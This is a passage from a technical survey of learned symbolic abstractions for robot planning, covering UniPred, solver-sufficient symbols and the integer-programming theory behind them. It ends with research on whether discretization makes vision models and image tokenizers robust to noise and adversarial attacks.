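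A hill-climbing search then chooses among the accepted predicates, as in pix2pred. UniPred treats statements such as "no toy is on the table" separately. The robot must not wipe the table until this is true, but putting away a toy makes it true only if that toy was the last one. STRIPS requires each skill to have fixed effects, so UniPred instead computes such statements from the atoms for individual toys after each step of the plan. In a simulated table-cleaning task, this raised success on new problems from 0% to 93.4%.

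Wang and colleagues compared UniPred with IVNTR, which trains networks in the same way but finds the effects by tree search instead of asking a language model. They also trained a graph network and a transformer to copy the demonstrated actions. The table shows success on test problems that usually had more objects than the training problems:

| Domain | UniPred (%) | IVNTR (%) | Graph network (%) | Transformer (%) | UniPred: learning time | IVNTR: learning time |
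|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 95.2 | 94.0 | 11.6 | 4.4 | 20 min | 85 min |
| Blocks | 81.6 | 73.2 | 38.8 | 16.8 | 68 min | 216 min |
| Tools | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 196 min | 753 min |

The graph network solved 92.4% of the satellite problems and 89.2% of the blocks problems that were like those in training, so it had learned to solve problems like the demonstrations but not ones with more objects. Each domain had 500 demonstrations, far more than pix2pred needed.

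The language model mainly saved time. When Wang and colleagues removed the names of the skills and known predicates from its prompt, average success on new problems hardly changed, from 92.3% to 91.9%, but learning took 310 minutes instead of 95. The demonstrations evidently contained enough information to find useful predicates without these names. When the language model wrote the planning model in one attempt, without feedback from the data, average success on new problems was 25%, compared with 94.2% for the full system.

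Wang and colleagues then gave a real robot arm 20 demonstrations of each of two tasks, cleaning a table and retrieving objects from clutter. The table shows how often each system produced a workable plan from photographs of new problems:

| System | Table cleaning (%) | Retrieval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| UniPred | 92.0 | 98.0 |
| IVNTR, with UniPred's handling of "no toy is on the table" | 90.0 | 96.0 |
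| Pix2pred, given the right predicates and some true labels | 73.3 | 87.3 |
| Pix2pred, given the right predicates | 33.3 | 18.0 |
| ViLa, with hand-written constraints | 11.3 | 30.0 |
| ViLa, with demonstrations | 0 | 13.3 |

Without this help, pix2pred didn't propose "hand empty" and labelled cluttered scenes too inconsistently to learn reliable rules. It had a perfect score at cleaning with Spot, but Athalye and colleagues had supplied "hand empty" there. The two studies also used different vision-language models and scenes. UniPred had the further advantage of training its networks on photographs from the same setup, while pix2pred had to transfer from a person's viewpoint to a robot's.

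UniPred's networks were less accurate on unfamiliar objects and backgrounds. After Wang and colleagues added altered copies of the training images, accuracy under those conditions was 97% for "in box" and 88% for "hand empty". This kind of training also allows reasoning shortcuts, because a network can satisfy the loss by detecting any visual feature that changes at the right moments, even one unrelated to the predicate's name.

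Candidates can also come from sources other than language. *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (Keller, Tanneberg and Peters, 2025) clusters measurements such as the relative positions of objects, then searches for a useful subset of the clusters. In *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (Lorang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a person compares pictures and marks which ones show the same state. A logic solver then finds predicates and rules that fit the resulting graph, much as in Bonet and Geffner's work. The method needs as few as five demonstrations and no true-or-false labels, but it assumes the graph is complete and free of errors.

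### Checking a symbolic plan with a continuous model

Even correct labels omit details that can matter to a plan, such as how close a block is to the edge of the one below. *Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data* addresses this by training two networks to predict how blocks move. One passes its information through bits, which become the planner's symbols, and the other through real numbers. Both learn from 160,000 random simulated actions, without a vision-language model.

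Discretization made the predictions less accurate. The average prediction error was 3.34 cm for the network with bits and 2.01 cm for the one with real numbers. The difference matters because a plan succeeds only if the blocks end up within 5 cm of their goal positions, and errors add up over several actions.

Blocks with the same symbols can respond differently to the same action, so the learned rules are probabilistic, as in PPDDL. The system creates 100 versions of the PDDL file, each with one randomly chosen outcome per rule, and runs a planner on all of them. It then simulates the resulting plans with the more accurate network, starting with the most frequent plan, and accepts the first whose predicted result is within 7 cm of the goal. If none is, the system searches directly through continuous states.

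Allowing several outcomes raised the success rate of purely symbolic planning from 62.4% to 71.7% for problems made with one action, and from 22.3% to 28.9% for those made with five. The check was fairly reliable: 94.2% of the accepted plans worked, and 90.9% of the rejected ones would have failed. With continuous search as a fallback, the system succeeded about as often as continuous search alone.

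The symbols mainly saved time on easy problems. The system solved about 60% of problems symbolically, in 0.006 seconds on average, compared with 0.93 seconds for continuous search on the same problems. The rest took about six seconds either way. With four blocks, the average over all problems fell from 8.6 to 4.8 seconds. Observing the blocks again and replanning after each action raised success on five-action problems from 60% to 72%, but nearly all of the improvement came from the continuous search. The symbolic planner does not benefit from a new observation if it has no rule for the action it needs.

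Keller and colleagues deal with the same loss of information without a continuous model. Their system generates several symbolic plans and chooses the one most similar to a demonstrated plan. This favours plans that are likely to work, but it could reject a good plan that differs from the demonstrations.

### Symbolic planning against direct policies

A *direct policy* maps an image to an action without a symbolic state or a planner. On Wang and colleagues' real robot, a direct policy called ACT, which turns camera images into arm movements, completed none of the tasks. UniPred scored 0.78 on table cleaning and 0.87 on retrieval, where 1 means success on the first attempt every time. A person who chose the skills by hand scored 0.87 and 0.95. ACT was still useful for single skills, and UniPred used it to push and pull a box.

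*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether larger models need less help from symbols. It uses open models from the Qwen3.5 family, with 4, 9 or 27 billion parameters, in two household simulators, VirtualHome and ALFWorld. The tasks are ones such as heating an object and putting it away.

Their agent first explores the house. A vision-language model proposes facts from each image, but a controlling program accepts a fact about an object's location only after views from several angles or a successful interaction support it. The agent then plans with PDDL rules. As the language model writes a plan, a filter blocks any text that doesn't spell out an action whose preconditions currently hold. A tree search compares many continuations and estimates how far each is from the goal.

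The direct policies received the same kind of images and chose one action at a time. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed:

| Agent | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic planning, 4 billion parameters | 94.5 | 90.3 |
| Symbolic planning, 9 billion | 99.5 | 97.8 |
| Symbolic planning, 27 billion | 99.0 | 95.5 |
| Direct policy, 4 billion | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Direct policy, 9 billion | 10.0 | 6.0 |
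| Direct policy, 27 billion | 62.5 | 26.9 |
| Direct policy, Gemini 3 Flash | 91.0 | 50.8 |

The smallest model with symbolic planning did better than every direct policy, including Google's commercial model Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini came close in VirtualHome, where plans are short, but not in ALFWorld, where some plans need up to 30 actions.

The comparison favours the symbolic agent because it starts with correct PDDL rules, while the direct policies have to work out from images and error messages what each action requires and changes. The results therefore show the value of having correct rules, not of learning them. The main results also don't include an ordinary planner working from the same facts, so it's hard to tell how much the language model contributes to the planning.

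In ALFWorld, the largest model's success rate was 95.5% with both the rule-based filter and the search, but 32.3% with the filter alone and 29.2% with the search alone. The filter prevents impossible actions but not pointless ones, and without it, much of the search goes to actions that can't happen.

Most of the remaining failures came from perception. Averaged over the three model sizes, the agent missed or misplaced a relevant object in 2.3% of VirtualHome tasks and 4.5% of ALFWorld tasks. Once it had the right facts, it failed to reach the goal in only about 1% of ALFWorld tasks. In a typical error, the agent overlooked a fork that blended into the tabletop, so the planner had no atom for the fork.

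## Symbols chosen to make planning cheaper

Pix2pred's search keeps the predicates that make the demonstrations easiest to plan. *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning* (2022) describes an earlier score of this kind, which estimates how long a planner would take with each set of predicates. In both cases, the candidate predicates come from outside the planning problem, from a vision-language model or a grammar. In *What Makes a Good Symbol for Hybrid Discrete-Continuous Planning?*, Pan, Liu and Mao (2026) derive symbols from the problem itself. They call a symbol *solver-sufficient* if fixing its value makes the remaining problem easier to solve without ruling out the best solution.

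For example, a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. Once it has chosen a side, it can start with a rough path and improve it by small changes, but these changes can't turn a path on the left into one on the right, because the paths in between hit the obstacle. The choice of side is therefore a good symbol. It stands for a set of possible decisions, unlike on(A,B), which stands for a set of states.

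### Searching over symbols, then solving

Let *x* be all the decisions in a plan, *h*(*x*) the cost of the plan, and Φ(*x*) the values of its symbols. Then

$$\min_x h(x)=\min_{\psi}\ \min_{x:\,\Phi(x)=\psi} h(x)$$

The outer search tries each combination of symbol values ψ, and the inner problem finds the best plan with those values. The equation holds for any symbols, but it saves time only if the inner problems are easy and there aren't too many of them. If every plan had its own symbol, each inner problem would be trivial, but there would be too many for the outer search to try.

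Optimization has a similar idea called a *backdoor*, a small set of whole-number variables that lets a solver solve the whole problem by trying values for only those variables. In *Finding Backdoors to Integer Programs*, Khalil, Vaezipoor and Dilkina (2021) recount that researchers had found backdoors of 10 to 20 variables in some problems with hundreds or thousands of variables. A backdoor is specific to one problem and its particular numbers, whereas Pan and colleagues want symbols that work for every starting position and goal of a task.

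### Why whole-number constraints can sometimes go

A block follows one set of linear equations while a finger pushes it and another while nothing touches it. A system whose linear rules change from mode to mode like this is *piecewise affine*. Planning for it means solving a *mixed-integer linear program*, in which some variables must be 0 or 1, such as whether a finger is touching the block, and others are real numbers, such as positions and forces. If the 0-or-1 variables could also take values in between, this would be an ordinary linear program, which computers solve quickly, but its best solution might set a contact variable to 0.5, which corresponds to neither touching nor not touching.

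Suppose a robot can push at three points, any two pushes would get in each other's way, and it wants to make as many pushes as possible. The constraints are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&1&1\\1&0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}z_1\\z_2\\z_3\end{pmatrix}\le\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The robot can make only one push. Without the whole-number constraints, the best solution is half a push at each point, for a meaningless total of 1.5.

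The halves come from the determinant of the matrix. A linear program like this one has a best solution at a corner of the set of allowed values, where enough constraints hold exactly to fix every variable. Solving those equations gives whole numbers divided by a determinant, which is 2 here. A matrix is *totally unimodular* if every square matrix formed from its rows and columns has a determinant of −1, 0 or 1. If the constraint matrix has this property and the limits on the right are whole numbers, all corners have whole-number coordinates, so dropping the whole-number constraints doesn't change the best achievable value.

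Once z1 is fixed, the remaining columns, for z2 and z3, form a totally unimodular matrix, so the robot can solve the example with two linear programs, one with z1 = 0 and one with z1 = 1. Both give a total of one push. The sum *s* = z1 + z2 + z3 would also work as a symbol. For a fixed *s*, the constraint z1 + z2 ≤ 1 becomes z3 ≥ *s* − 1, which limits only one variable.

Bader, Hildebrand and colleagues (2015), in *Mixed Integer Reformulations of Integer Programs and the Affine TU-dimension of a Matrix*, worked out the general theory for problems with only whole-number variables. They proved that if fixing a few sums and differences of the variables leaves a totally unimodular matrix, only those have to be whole numbers. They also proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a problem with *n* variables needs *n* such sums and differences, so nobody knows a fast general method for finding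 the smallest set.

Pan and colleagues extended the theory to mixed problems some months after *Folding Mixed-Integer Linear Programs and Reflection Symmetries* (2026) had done so in a different form. In Pan and colleagues' version, the constraints that link contacts to motion must depend on the contacts only through the symbols and any equations that already hold. Once the symbols have values, one linear program can choose the contacts and another the motion. With *k* symbols and *n* variables that are 0 or 1, there are at most (2*n* + 1)ᵏ combinations of symbol values to try, so the method is practical when *k* is small.

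### Adding a symbol only when necessary

Pan and colleagues find the symbols with a loop called *counterexample-guided partition refinement*. Like L*, it starts with a coarse description and refines it whenever a check fails. One of their examples has four variables, a constraint on z4 − z3, and two links to the motion, which depend on z3 + z4 and z1 − z2 + z3 + z4.

1. The program starts with the combinations that the links need, so the symbols are z3 + z4 and z1 − z2 + z3 + z4.
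2. It checks whether the remaining constraints and the symbols together form a totally unimodular matrix. They don't, because z4 − z3 and z3 + z4 give a determinant of −2.
3. It tries to express the same information differently, which costs no extra symbol. Subtracting the first symbol from the second gives z3 + z4 and z1 − z2, but the determinant of −2 remains.
4. It finds a smallest part of the matrix that fails and turns one variable from that part into a symbol of its own. Choosing z3 gives the symbols z4, z1 − z2 and z3.
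5. It repeats the check. This time the matrix passes, and the program stops with three symbols for four variables.

The loop always ends, since in the worst case every variable becomes a symbol. It doesn't guarantee the smallest number of symbols.

### Six exact tasks

Pan and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks. In MPushT, four pushers move a T-shaped block into position. In Hook, a gripper uses a hook to pull a block, and in Shelf, a robot packs objects. In the other three, a robotic hand turns a cube, a cuboid or a pen. The program found the symbols for each task in less than two seconds. It had to do this only once per task, because the symbols don't depend on the start or the goal.

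For comparison, Pan and colleagues ran pix2pred and CoCo. Cauligi, Culbertson and colleagues (2021), in *CoCo*, train a network on solved problems to guess all the discrete values at once, which leaves a single easy problem. Speeds are relative to solving the whole program directly, so 2 means twice as fast:

| Task | Solver-sufficient symbols: success | Speed | CoCo: success | Speed | Pix2pred: success | Speed |
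|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPushT | 1.00 | 4.81 | 0.75 | 3.57 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Hook | 1.00 | 3.07 | 0.63 | 3.18 | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| Shelf | 0.94 | 2.77 | 0.75 | 1.39 | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| Cube | 0.88 | 1.53 | 0.69 | 2.70 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Cuboid | 0.94 | 1.34 | 0.81 | 1.61 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| Pen | 0.88 | 1.94 | 0.75 | 1.28 | 0.75 | 0.01 |

CoCo was faster on three tasks but succeeded less often on all six, since a wrong guess can rule out the best solution. Pix2pred succeeded about as often as the new method on several tasks but was far slower than using no symbols at all. It was built to generalize from a few demonstrations, not to speed up this kind of program, so its speed here is a poor measure of its value elsewhere.

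To check that the symbols kept the best solution, Pan and colleagues solved each test problem exactly, read off the solution's symbol values, and solved the linear program that remained with those values fixed. The linear program reached the true optimum in every tested state. The theorem predicts this, so the result mainly confirms that the code is correct. The robot still failed some tasks because it plans only a few steps ahead and can commit to a contact too early. On the cube, requiring the robot to hold each choice for a minimum number of steps removed these failures.

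### Why some human concepts help

On MPushT, one symbol the program found is the number of pushes that turn the T one way minus the number that turn it the other way. People would call this "pushing clockwise". Pix2pred's predicates for the same task included "stem pointing down right", which describes the scene but doesn't determine which action to take.

Pan and colleagues then asked which human-defined symbols are useful to a solver. They wrote nine versions of the MPushT program by hand, with 127 yes-or-no variables in total, and measured each variable's *task necessity* and *solver necessity*. Task necessity is how much success falls when the variable is disabled. Solver necessity is the share of symbol combinations that leave only one possible value for the variable. A variable with high solver necessity expresses a choice the solver must make.

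Variables with higher solver necessity mattered more for success, and a larger share of them had a clear meaning to people. For example, a push at the bottom of the T's stem scored higher on both measures than a push at a corner of its top bar, which neighbouring pushes can replace. This suggests people name some distinctions because they have to make them before they can work out the details. But the evidence comes from a single task and from variables that Pan and colleagues chose.

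### Valleys and ridges

A neural network has no constraint matrix to check, so Pan and colleagues treat a trained network as a landscape in which each possible action has an *energy* that is low if the action is good. They mostly used *diffusion policies*, networks that turn random noise into an action by removing the noise step by step. The energy of an action is the size of the network's errors when it removes noise from that action. A *descent* starts with an action and gradually changes it to lower its energy.

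A descent can get stuck in a shallow valley. Many optimizers can climb a little, so Pan and colleagues give them a *barrier budget*, τ, which limits how far a descent may rise above the lowest energy it has reached so far. A region needs no further symbol if every starting point in it has a path within this budget to an energy within τ of the region's minimum.

Suppose the energy along a line has one valley on the left and a deeper one on the right, with a ridge between them, and τ is 0.5:

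| Left valley | Ridge | Right valley | Descent starting on the left | Split? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 0 | stuck at 1.0 | yes |
| 1.0 | 1.4 | 0 | climbs 0.4 and reaches 0 | no |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 0 | stuck at 0.3, which is good enough | no |

In the first row, the program puts a threshold at the ridge, and the new symbol indicates which side an action is on. The robot then runs one descent on each side and keeps the better result. In the last row, the two valleys may be completely different ways of acting, but neither is much worse than the other, so the solver doesn't need to distinguish them.

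Real actions have many dimensions, and the program can only sample them:

1. For states taken from demonstrations, it runs many descents with random starting points. It connects nearby points and estimates the highest energy along each connection.
2. It looks for valleys that are more than τ worse than the best point in their region and that a descent can't leave without climbing more than τ.
3. It runs more descents near the ridge of each such valley, in case it missed a lower way out.
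4. If the valley is still a trap, the program finds the lowest pass to a deeper valley and the direction in which the slope reverses there. The new symbol tells which side of the pass an action is on, measured along that direction.
5. It repeats the check until it finds no more traps or reaches a time limit.

### Fewer descents, not more successes

Three of the five test tasks come from *Towards Diverse Behaviors* (Jia, Blessing and colleagues, 2024), which provides recordings of people solving each task in several ways. The Avoiding task has 24 routes around obstacles. Pushing has four ways to move two blocks into two target zones. In Aligning, the robot pushes a hollow box from the inside or the outside. In the other two tasks, a real robot puts blocks into matching baskets or openings.

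Pan and colleagues added symbols to a trained diffusion policy without changing its weights. "Descents" is the number needed to come within τ of the best known energy with a probability of 99.9%:

| Task | Without symbols: success | Descents | With symbols: success | Descents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding | 1.00 | 7.03 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Pushing | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Aligning | 0.94 | 10.31 | 0.84 | 2.41 |
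| Matching (real robot) | 0.75 | 5.15 | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| Sorting (real robot) | 0.88 | 1.68 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The symbols reduced the number of descents on four tasks but didn't make the robot noticeably more successful on any of them. When Pan and colleagues ran one descent in every region, the best result was within τ of the best known energy in 95% of tested states. In the six earlier tasks, it matched the best known energy exactly in all tested states.

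One descent was already enough on Pushing, so there was nothing to gain. The task has four solutions, but a network doesn't necessarily have four valleys in every state. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) found little sign that the robot policies it examined had learned several alternatives, probably because there were too few demonstrations to show more than one way of acting in similar situations.

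On Aligning, success fell from 0.94 to 0.84. Allowing more steps per descent raised it to 0.88, and sampling 20% more points when looking for symbols brought it back to 0.94. The barrier budget also had a large effect there:

| τ | Symbols | Regions that still contain traps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6 | 87% | 0.66 |
| 0.125 | 6 | 35% | 0.72 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0% | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 0.81 |
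| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0.94 |

With a very small budget, the program treats every bump as a ridge. With a budget of 1, it uses no symbols, and the robot matches its best performance with them. The number of symbols therefore depends on both the task and how capable the optimizer is assumed to be. It also grows with plan length. On Aligning, it rose from 4 for four-step plans to 8 for 16-step plans, while success fell from 0.84 to 0.63.

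### Clusters are not always useful symbols

A more familiar way to get symbols from a network is to cluster its outputs. Pan and colleagues tried this with the same energy and optimizer, treating each cluster as a region:

| Regions | Avoiding: success | Descents | Pushing: success | Descents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 7.03 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Clusters of actions | 1.00 | 16.25 | 0.88 | 4.00 |
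| Clusters of descent endpoints | 1.00 | 21.25 | 0.84 | 3.62 |
| Solver-sufficient symbols | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Clustering was worse than using no regions. On Pushing, the clusters required about four descents when one would have been enough, possibly because they separated the four ways of solving the task. A person might want names for those four ways, but a solver that needs only one good plan gains nothing from checking each.

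### Steering by fixing a symbol

Symbols can also give people some control over a network's behaviour. Pan and colleagues used a vision-language model to describe videos of the robot acting in different regions, for example as "pushing from outside". A user can then fix the symbol values of the preferred region so that the robot considers only actions inside it, without any further training of the network.

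On Avoiding, the robot always reached the goal, and it passed on the requested side in 94% of trials for one preference and 100% for the other. On Aligning, it succeeded in 75% and 83% of trials for the two preferences, and it followed the preference in 75% and 81% of those successful trials. Pan and colleagues didn't compare this with other ways of steering a policy. Fixing a symbol can't produce a behaviour that the network never learned, and two equally good behaviours may end up in the same region, as in the last row of the valley example.

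### Where the symbols come from

Pan and colleagues derive symbols from what a robot's solver requires, whereas Konidaris and colleagues derived them from what its skills require. In the six exact tasks, the program computes the symbols from the constraints, without a learner or examples. People still have to write those constraints, including variables such as "push at this contact point". The program determines which of these distinctions matter and how to combine them, but it doesn't find contact points in pixels.

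Even an exactly stated problem can have more than one suitable vocabulary. In the example with three pushes, any one of z1, z2, z3 or their sum would work as the only symbol. Two programs could choose different symbols and still find equally good plans.

The neural version depends more on learning. Its network had already learned from demonstrations, and the program also takes its sample states from them. Pan and colleagues write that their method needs neither a dataset nor training, but in this version it only avoids a separate training set for the symbols, such as pictures labelled "left" and "right".

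The valleys may also differ between networks trained on the same data. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained ten diffusion policies to turn a T-shaped block by 180 degrees, which works equally well in either direction. They paired every demonstration with its mirror image, so the data favoured neither direction. Each policy still favoured one direction, choosing it in 97.6% of trials on average, and that direction varied between training runs. If the energy landscapes differ in the same way, the refinement loop could find different symbols in each network. Changing the training method to match similar actions with similar noise preserved both directions much better, so the training method can affect which choices remain for a symbol to express.

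The symbols are also limited by their form. Each one divides the space of actions along a straight line, or a hyperplane in higher dimensions, so a curved ridge may need several. Pan and colleagues found that quadratic symbols could follow such a ridge with fewer directions and more success, but quadratic symbols are harder to interpret. Whatever shape the symbols take, the guarantee for neural networks covers only the sampled points. The optimizer might still get stuck in a local minimum between those points, and it may fail to find a good path even where one exists.

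## Whether discretization protects decisions from noise and attack

Suppose a sensor reports a number between 0 and 1 for "the gripper holds A", and the robot rounds it to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5. Noise of up to 0.05 can't change the symbol if the reading is 0.8, but it can if the reading is 0.49. Rounding removes the error in the first case but can turn it into the largest possible error in the second.

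On average, these two effects cancel out if nothing keeps the readings away from the threshold. If the readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the noise evenly between −0.05 and 0.05, the average error without rounding is 0.025. With rounding, 2.5% of the readings flip, and each flip is an error of 1, so the average is still 0.025. Rounding just replaces many small errors with a few large ones. Rounding helps when training has pushed most readings towards 0 or 1, as Latplan's training does for its useful bits.

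Deliberate changes are worse than random ones. An attacker who chooses the noise can flip every reading within 0.05 of the threshold, which is 10% of all readings. Both problems get worse with more symbols. With 100 independent readings, even random noise flips at least one 92% of the time.

If there are few enough symbols, a program can check a decision rule in every possible case, which is another possible advantage of symbols that doesn't depend on noise.

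### What merging states can cost

Even without noise, an agent can lose reward when it treats different states as the same. In 2006, Li, Walsh and Littman described five ways of merging states, each of which requires some quantity to be exactly equal across the merged states. One such quantity is the *optimal action value*, the total reward an agent can expect if it takes a certain action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Merging states that have the same optimal value for every action loses no reward, but few states match exactly.

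Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, therefore allowed the values to differ by up to ε. They proved that the agent then loses at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where γ is the discount factor, which makes a reward count for less the later it comes. Take ε = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, so that the total reward can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The bound builds up in three steps:

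1. Merging can shift a value by 0.01 at every future step, which adds up to 0.01 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.1.
2. The agent may overrate the action it chooses by 0.1 and underrate the best action by 0.1, so one choice can cost 0.2.
3. It can make such a choice at every step, for a total loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2.

A difference of 0.01 could therefore reduce the reward by a fifth of its largest possible value. At ε = 0.05 the bound reaches that largest value, 10, so it no longer excludes any possible loss. With γ = 0.99, the bound reaches the maximum at ε = 0.005.

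Actual losses can be much smaller than the bound. In a taxi problem with γ = 0.95, Abel and colleagues found no loss up to ε = 0.025, the point where the bound becomes meaningless. Beyond that, performance dropped suddenly because the merged states no longer contained information the taxi needed to reach its goal. In a grid of 40 cells where only moving up leads to reward, all cells in a row have the same values, so the 40 states merge into 10 without loss. An error in the agent's left-right position then can't change its decision.

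To find these groups, Abel and colleagues first had to solve the whole problem, which removes much of the reason for simplifying it. Merging states with similar rewards and transitions avoids this step, but the guarantee is far weaker. With 100 states and the same ε and γ as before, the bound on lost value is 1,802, even though the loss can't exceed 10.

Both bounds also assume that the agent knows which group it is in. They limit the loss from ignoring differences within a group. If noise moves the agent's reading into another group, the agent takes an action chosen for other states, and neither bound applies.

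### When coarse categories are worth having

Distinctions take effort to make, learn and store, so coarse categories can be worthwhile even when readings are perfect. Mandler (2016), in *The optimality of coarse categories in decision-making and information storage*, compared a few fine tests with many coarse ones. Three yes-or-no tests can distinguish eight groups, and so can one test with eight grades. Let κ(*e*) be the cost of a test with *e* categories. Yes-or-no tests are the only efficient choice if and only if

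$$\kappa(e)>\kappa(2)\,\lceil \log_2 e\rceil\quad\text{for every } e>2$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. An eight-grade test, for example, has to cost more than three yes-or-no tests. This condition allows the cost of extra categories to level off: going from a thousand categories to a million need only double it.

The result leaves open where the boundaries should go. *Bins* (Whitmeyer, 2026) addresses this for an agent that has to sort its beliefs into a limited number of categories without knowing which decisions it will face. A scheme is wasteful if another with no more categories is at least as good for every decision and better for some. Under a regularity assumption, all schemes that aren't wasteful have *convex* categories, meaning that if two beliefs share a category, so does every belief between them. These schemes are also hierarchical, with broad categories divided into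 finer ones. Convexity rules out pockets of one category inside another, but a belief can still lie at the edge of its category.

Limited information can also favour discrete actions. Some bacteria swim straight and then suddenly turn in a random direction instead of steering gradually. Betancourt, Leighton and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete turn strategies emerge in information-limited navigation*, calculated how fast a swimmer can climb a chemical gradient with a given amount of information per second. If the swimmer can't sense which way to turn, sudden turns are better. When information is scarce, it climbs 1.4 times as fast with random turns as with gradual steering, and twice as fast with complete reversals. As information increases, the best strategy uses three different turns, then five. But if the swimmer can sense which way to turn, gradual steering is as good as reversing when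 information is scarce and better than every discrete strategy when it isn't. The advantage of discrete actions here depends on what the swimmer can sense, so it doesn't carry over to every noisy sensor.

### Thermometer encoding and blocked gradients

Small, carefully chosen changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it, even when a person can't see the difference. One proposed defence was to replace each pixel's brightness with a thermometer code in the network's input. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, notes that with ten levels, brightness values of 0.72 and 0.75 receive the same code, so the change between them disappears.

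Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018) reported in *Thermometer Encoding* that accuracy under the strongest known attack rose from 50.00% to 79.16% on CIFAR-10 and from 93.20% to 94.30% on MNIST. For these results, they combined the code with *adversarial training*, in which the network also learns from altered images.

Stability inside the cells can't account for such a gain. The attacks on CIFAR-10 could change each value by up to 0.031. Ten levels have nine thresholds, and 56% of the brightness range lies within 0.031 of one of them, so an attack could change the codes of more than half the values if they were evenly spread.

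Later that year, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner identified another explanation in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Many attacks use gradients to find harmful changes to the input. A code that changes in steps has no useful gradient, so the search fails even though harmful changes still exist. An attacker can get around this with a smooth approximation of the code during the search.

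The original results already suggested that the direct attack on the defended network was too weak. Images altered to fool a different network reduced the defended network's accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack left it at 80%, even though an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, the code provided little protection by itself, and adding it to adversarial training gave worse results than adversarial training alone.

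### Discrete tokens on unfamiliar images

Images can also change without an attacker, for example when a network trained on photographs has to recognize sketches. Mao, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness*, tested whether discrete codes help networks handle such changes. A *vision transformer* splits an image into patches and turns each patch into a vector. Mao and colleagues either added a second vector from a learned codebook, much like the VQ-VAE's, or used the codebook vector alone. They trained all versions on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, with the same settings.

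The table gives accuracy in percent for their largest standard model, except in the last row, which gives an error score where lower is better:

| Test images | Pixels only | Discrete tokens only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 78.73 | 78.67 | 79.48 |
| Art and cartoons | 38.15 | 48.82 | 44.77 |
| Photographs in the style of paintings | 10.39 | 22.19 | 19.38 |
| Sketches | 28.60 | 39.10 | 34.59 |
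| Unusual backgrounds and viewpoints | 28.71 | 30.27 | 30.55 |
| Newly collected photographs | 67.34 | 66.52 | 68.05 |
| Photographs that often fool classifiers | 16.92 | 14.77 | 17.20 |
| Noise, blur and other corruption (error) | 53.51 | 55.21 | 46.22 |

Discrete tokens alone helped most with art, painted styles and sketches, where shapes remain but textures change. They did slightly worse than pixels alone on corrupted images, where one would expect cells that absorb noise to help most, but they did reduce the corruption error when the network was trained on more images. Tokens and pixels together did better than pixels alone on every test in the table.

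Mao and colleagues attribute the gain to the combined model relying more on shape. When an image had the shape of one object and the texture of another, the combined model classified it by shape 62% of the time, compared with 42% for the pixel model and 96% for people. Removing information about each patch's position lowered the combined model's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 79.5% to 56.3%, but the pixel model's only from 78.7% to 76.5%. Replacing the tokens with continuous features from another network didn't produce the same gain, so adding a second network doesn't by itself explain it. Discretization seems to have helped here by discarding texture, which is a different benefit from absorbing small errors.

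### Attacks on image tokenizers

Many newer systems use a *tokenizer* to turn each image into a sequence of codebook symbols. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, found that ordinary tokenizers offer almost no protection against attack. A classifier based on one of them, UniTok, correctly classified 99.2% of a set of photographs. When an attacker could change each colour value by at most 2 levels out of 255, its accuracy fell to 0.0%. Attacks designed only to change the encoder's output, without using any knowledge of the classifier's task, were often nearly as effective.

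Training the encoder to give altered images almost the same output as the originals restored accuracy under this attack to 92.1%, with no loss on unaltered photographs. Averaged over three datasets, accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 60.3%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 84.1% to 82.4%. Training with larger alterations gave more protection but reduced accuracy on ordinary images further. The codebook stayed the same throughout, so the improvement came from the encoder, which must keep its output inside a cell for the cell to protect a decision.

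Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, separated the effect of crossing an edge from the effect of going far beyond it. They compared two attacks on chest X-rays and on pictures of retinas and skin. One stopped pushing once a symbol had changed, while the other kept going. A classifier then made a diagnosis from the resulting codes. Its score is 1 if it is perfect and 0.5 if it is guessing:

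| Tokenizer | Score without attack | Stops after crossing: score | Symbols changed | Keeps going: score | Symbols changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGen VQ-16 | 0.863 | 0.864 | 96.7% | 0.836 | 98.0% |
| MedITok | 0.919 | 0.868 | 99.3% | 0.239 | 98.6% |
| UniTok | 0.907 | 0.886 | 99.0% | 0.721 | 99.0% |
| Finite scalar quantization | 0.855 | 0.764 | 96.5% | 0.769 | 80.6% |

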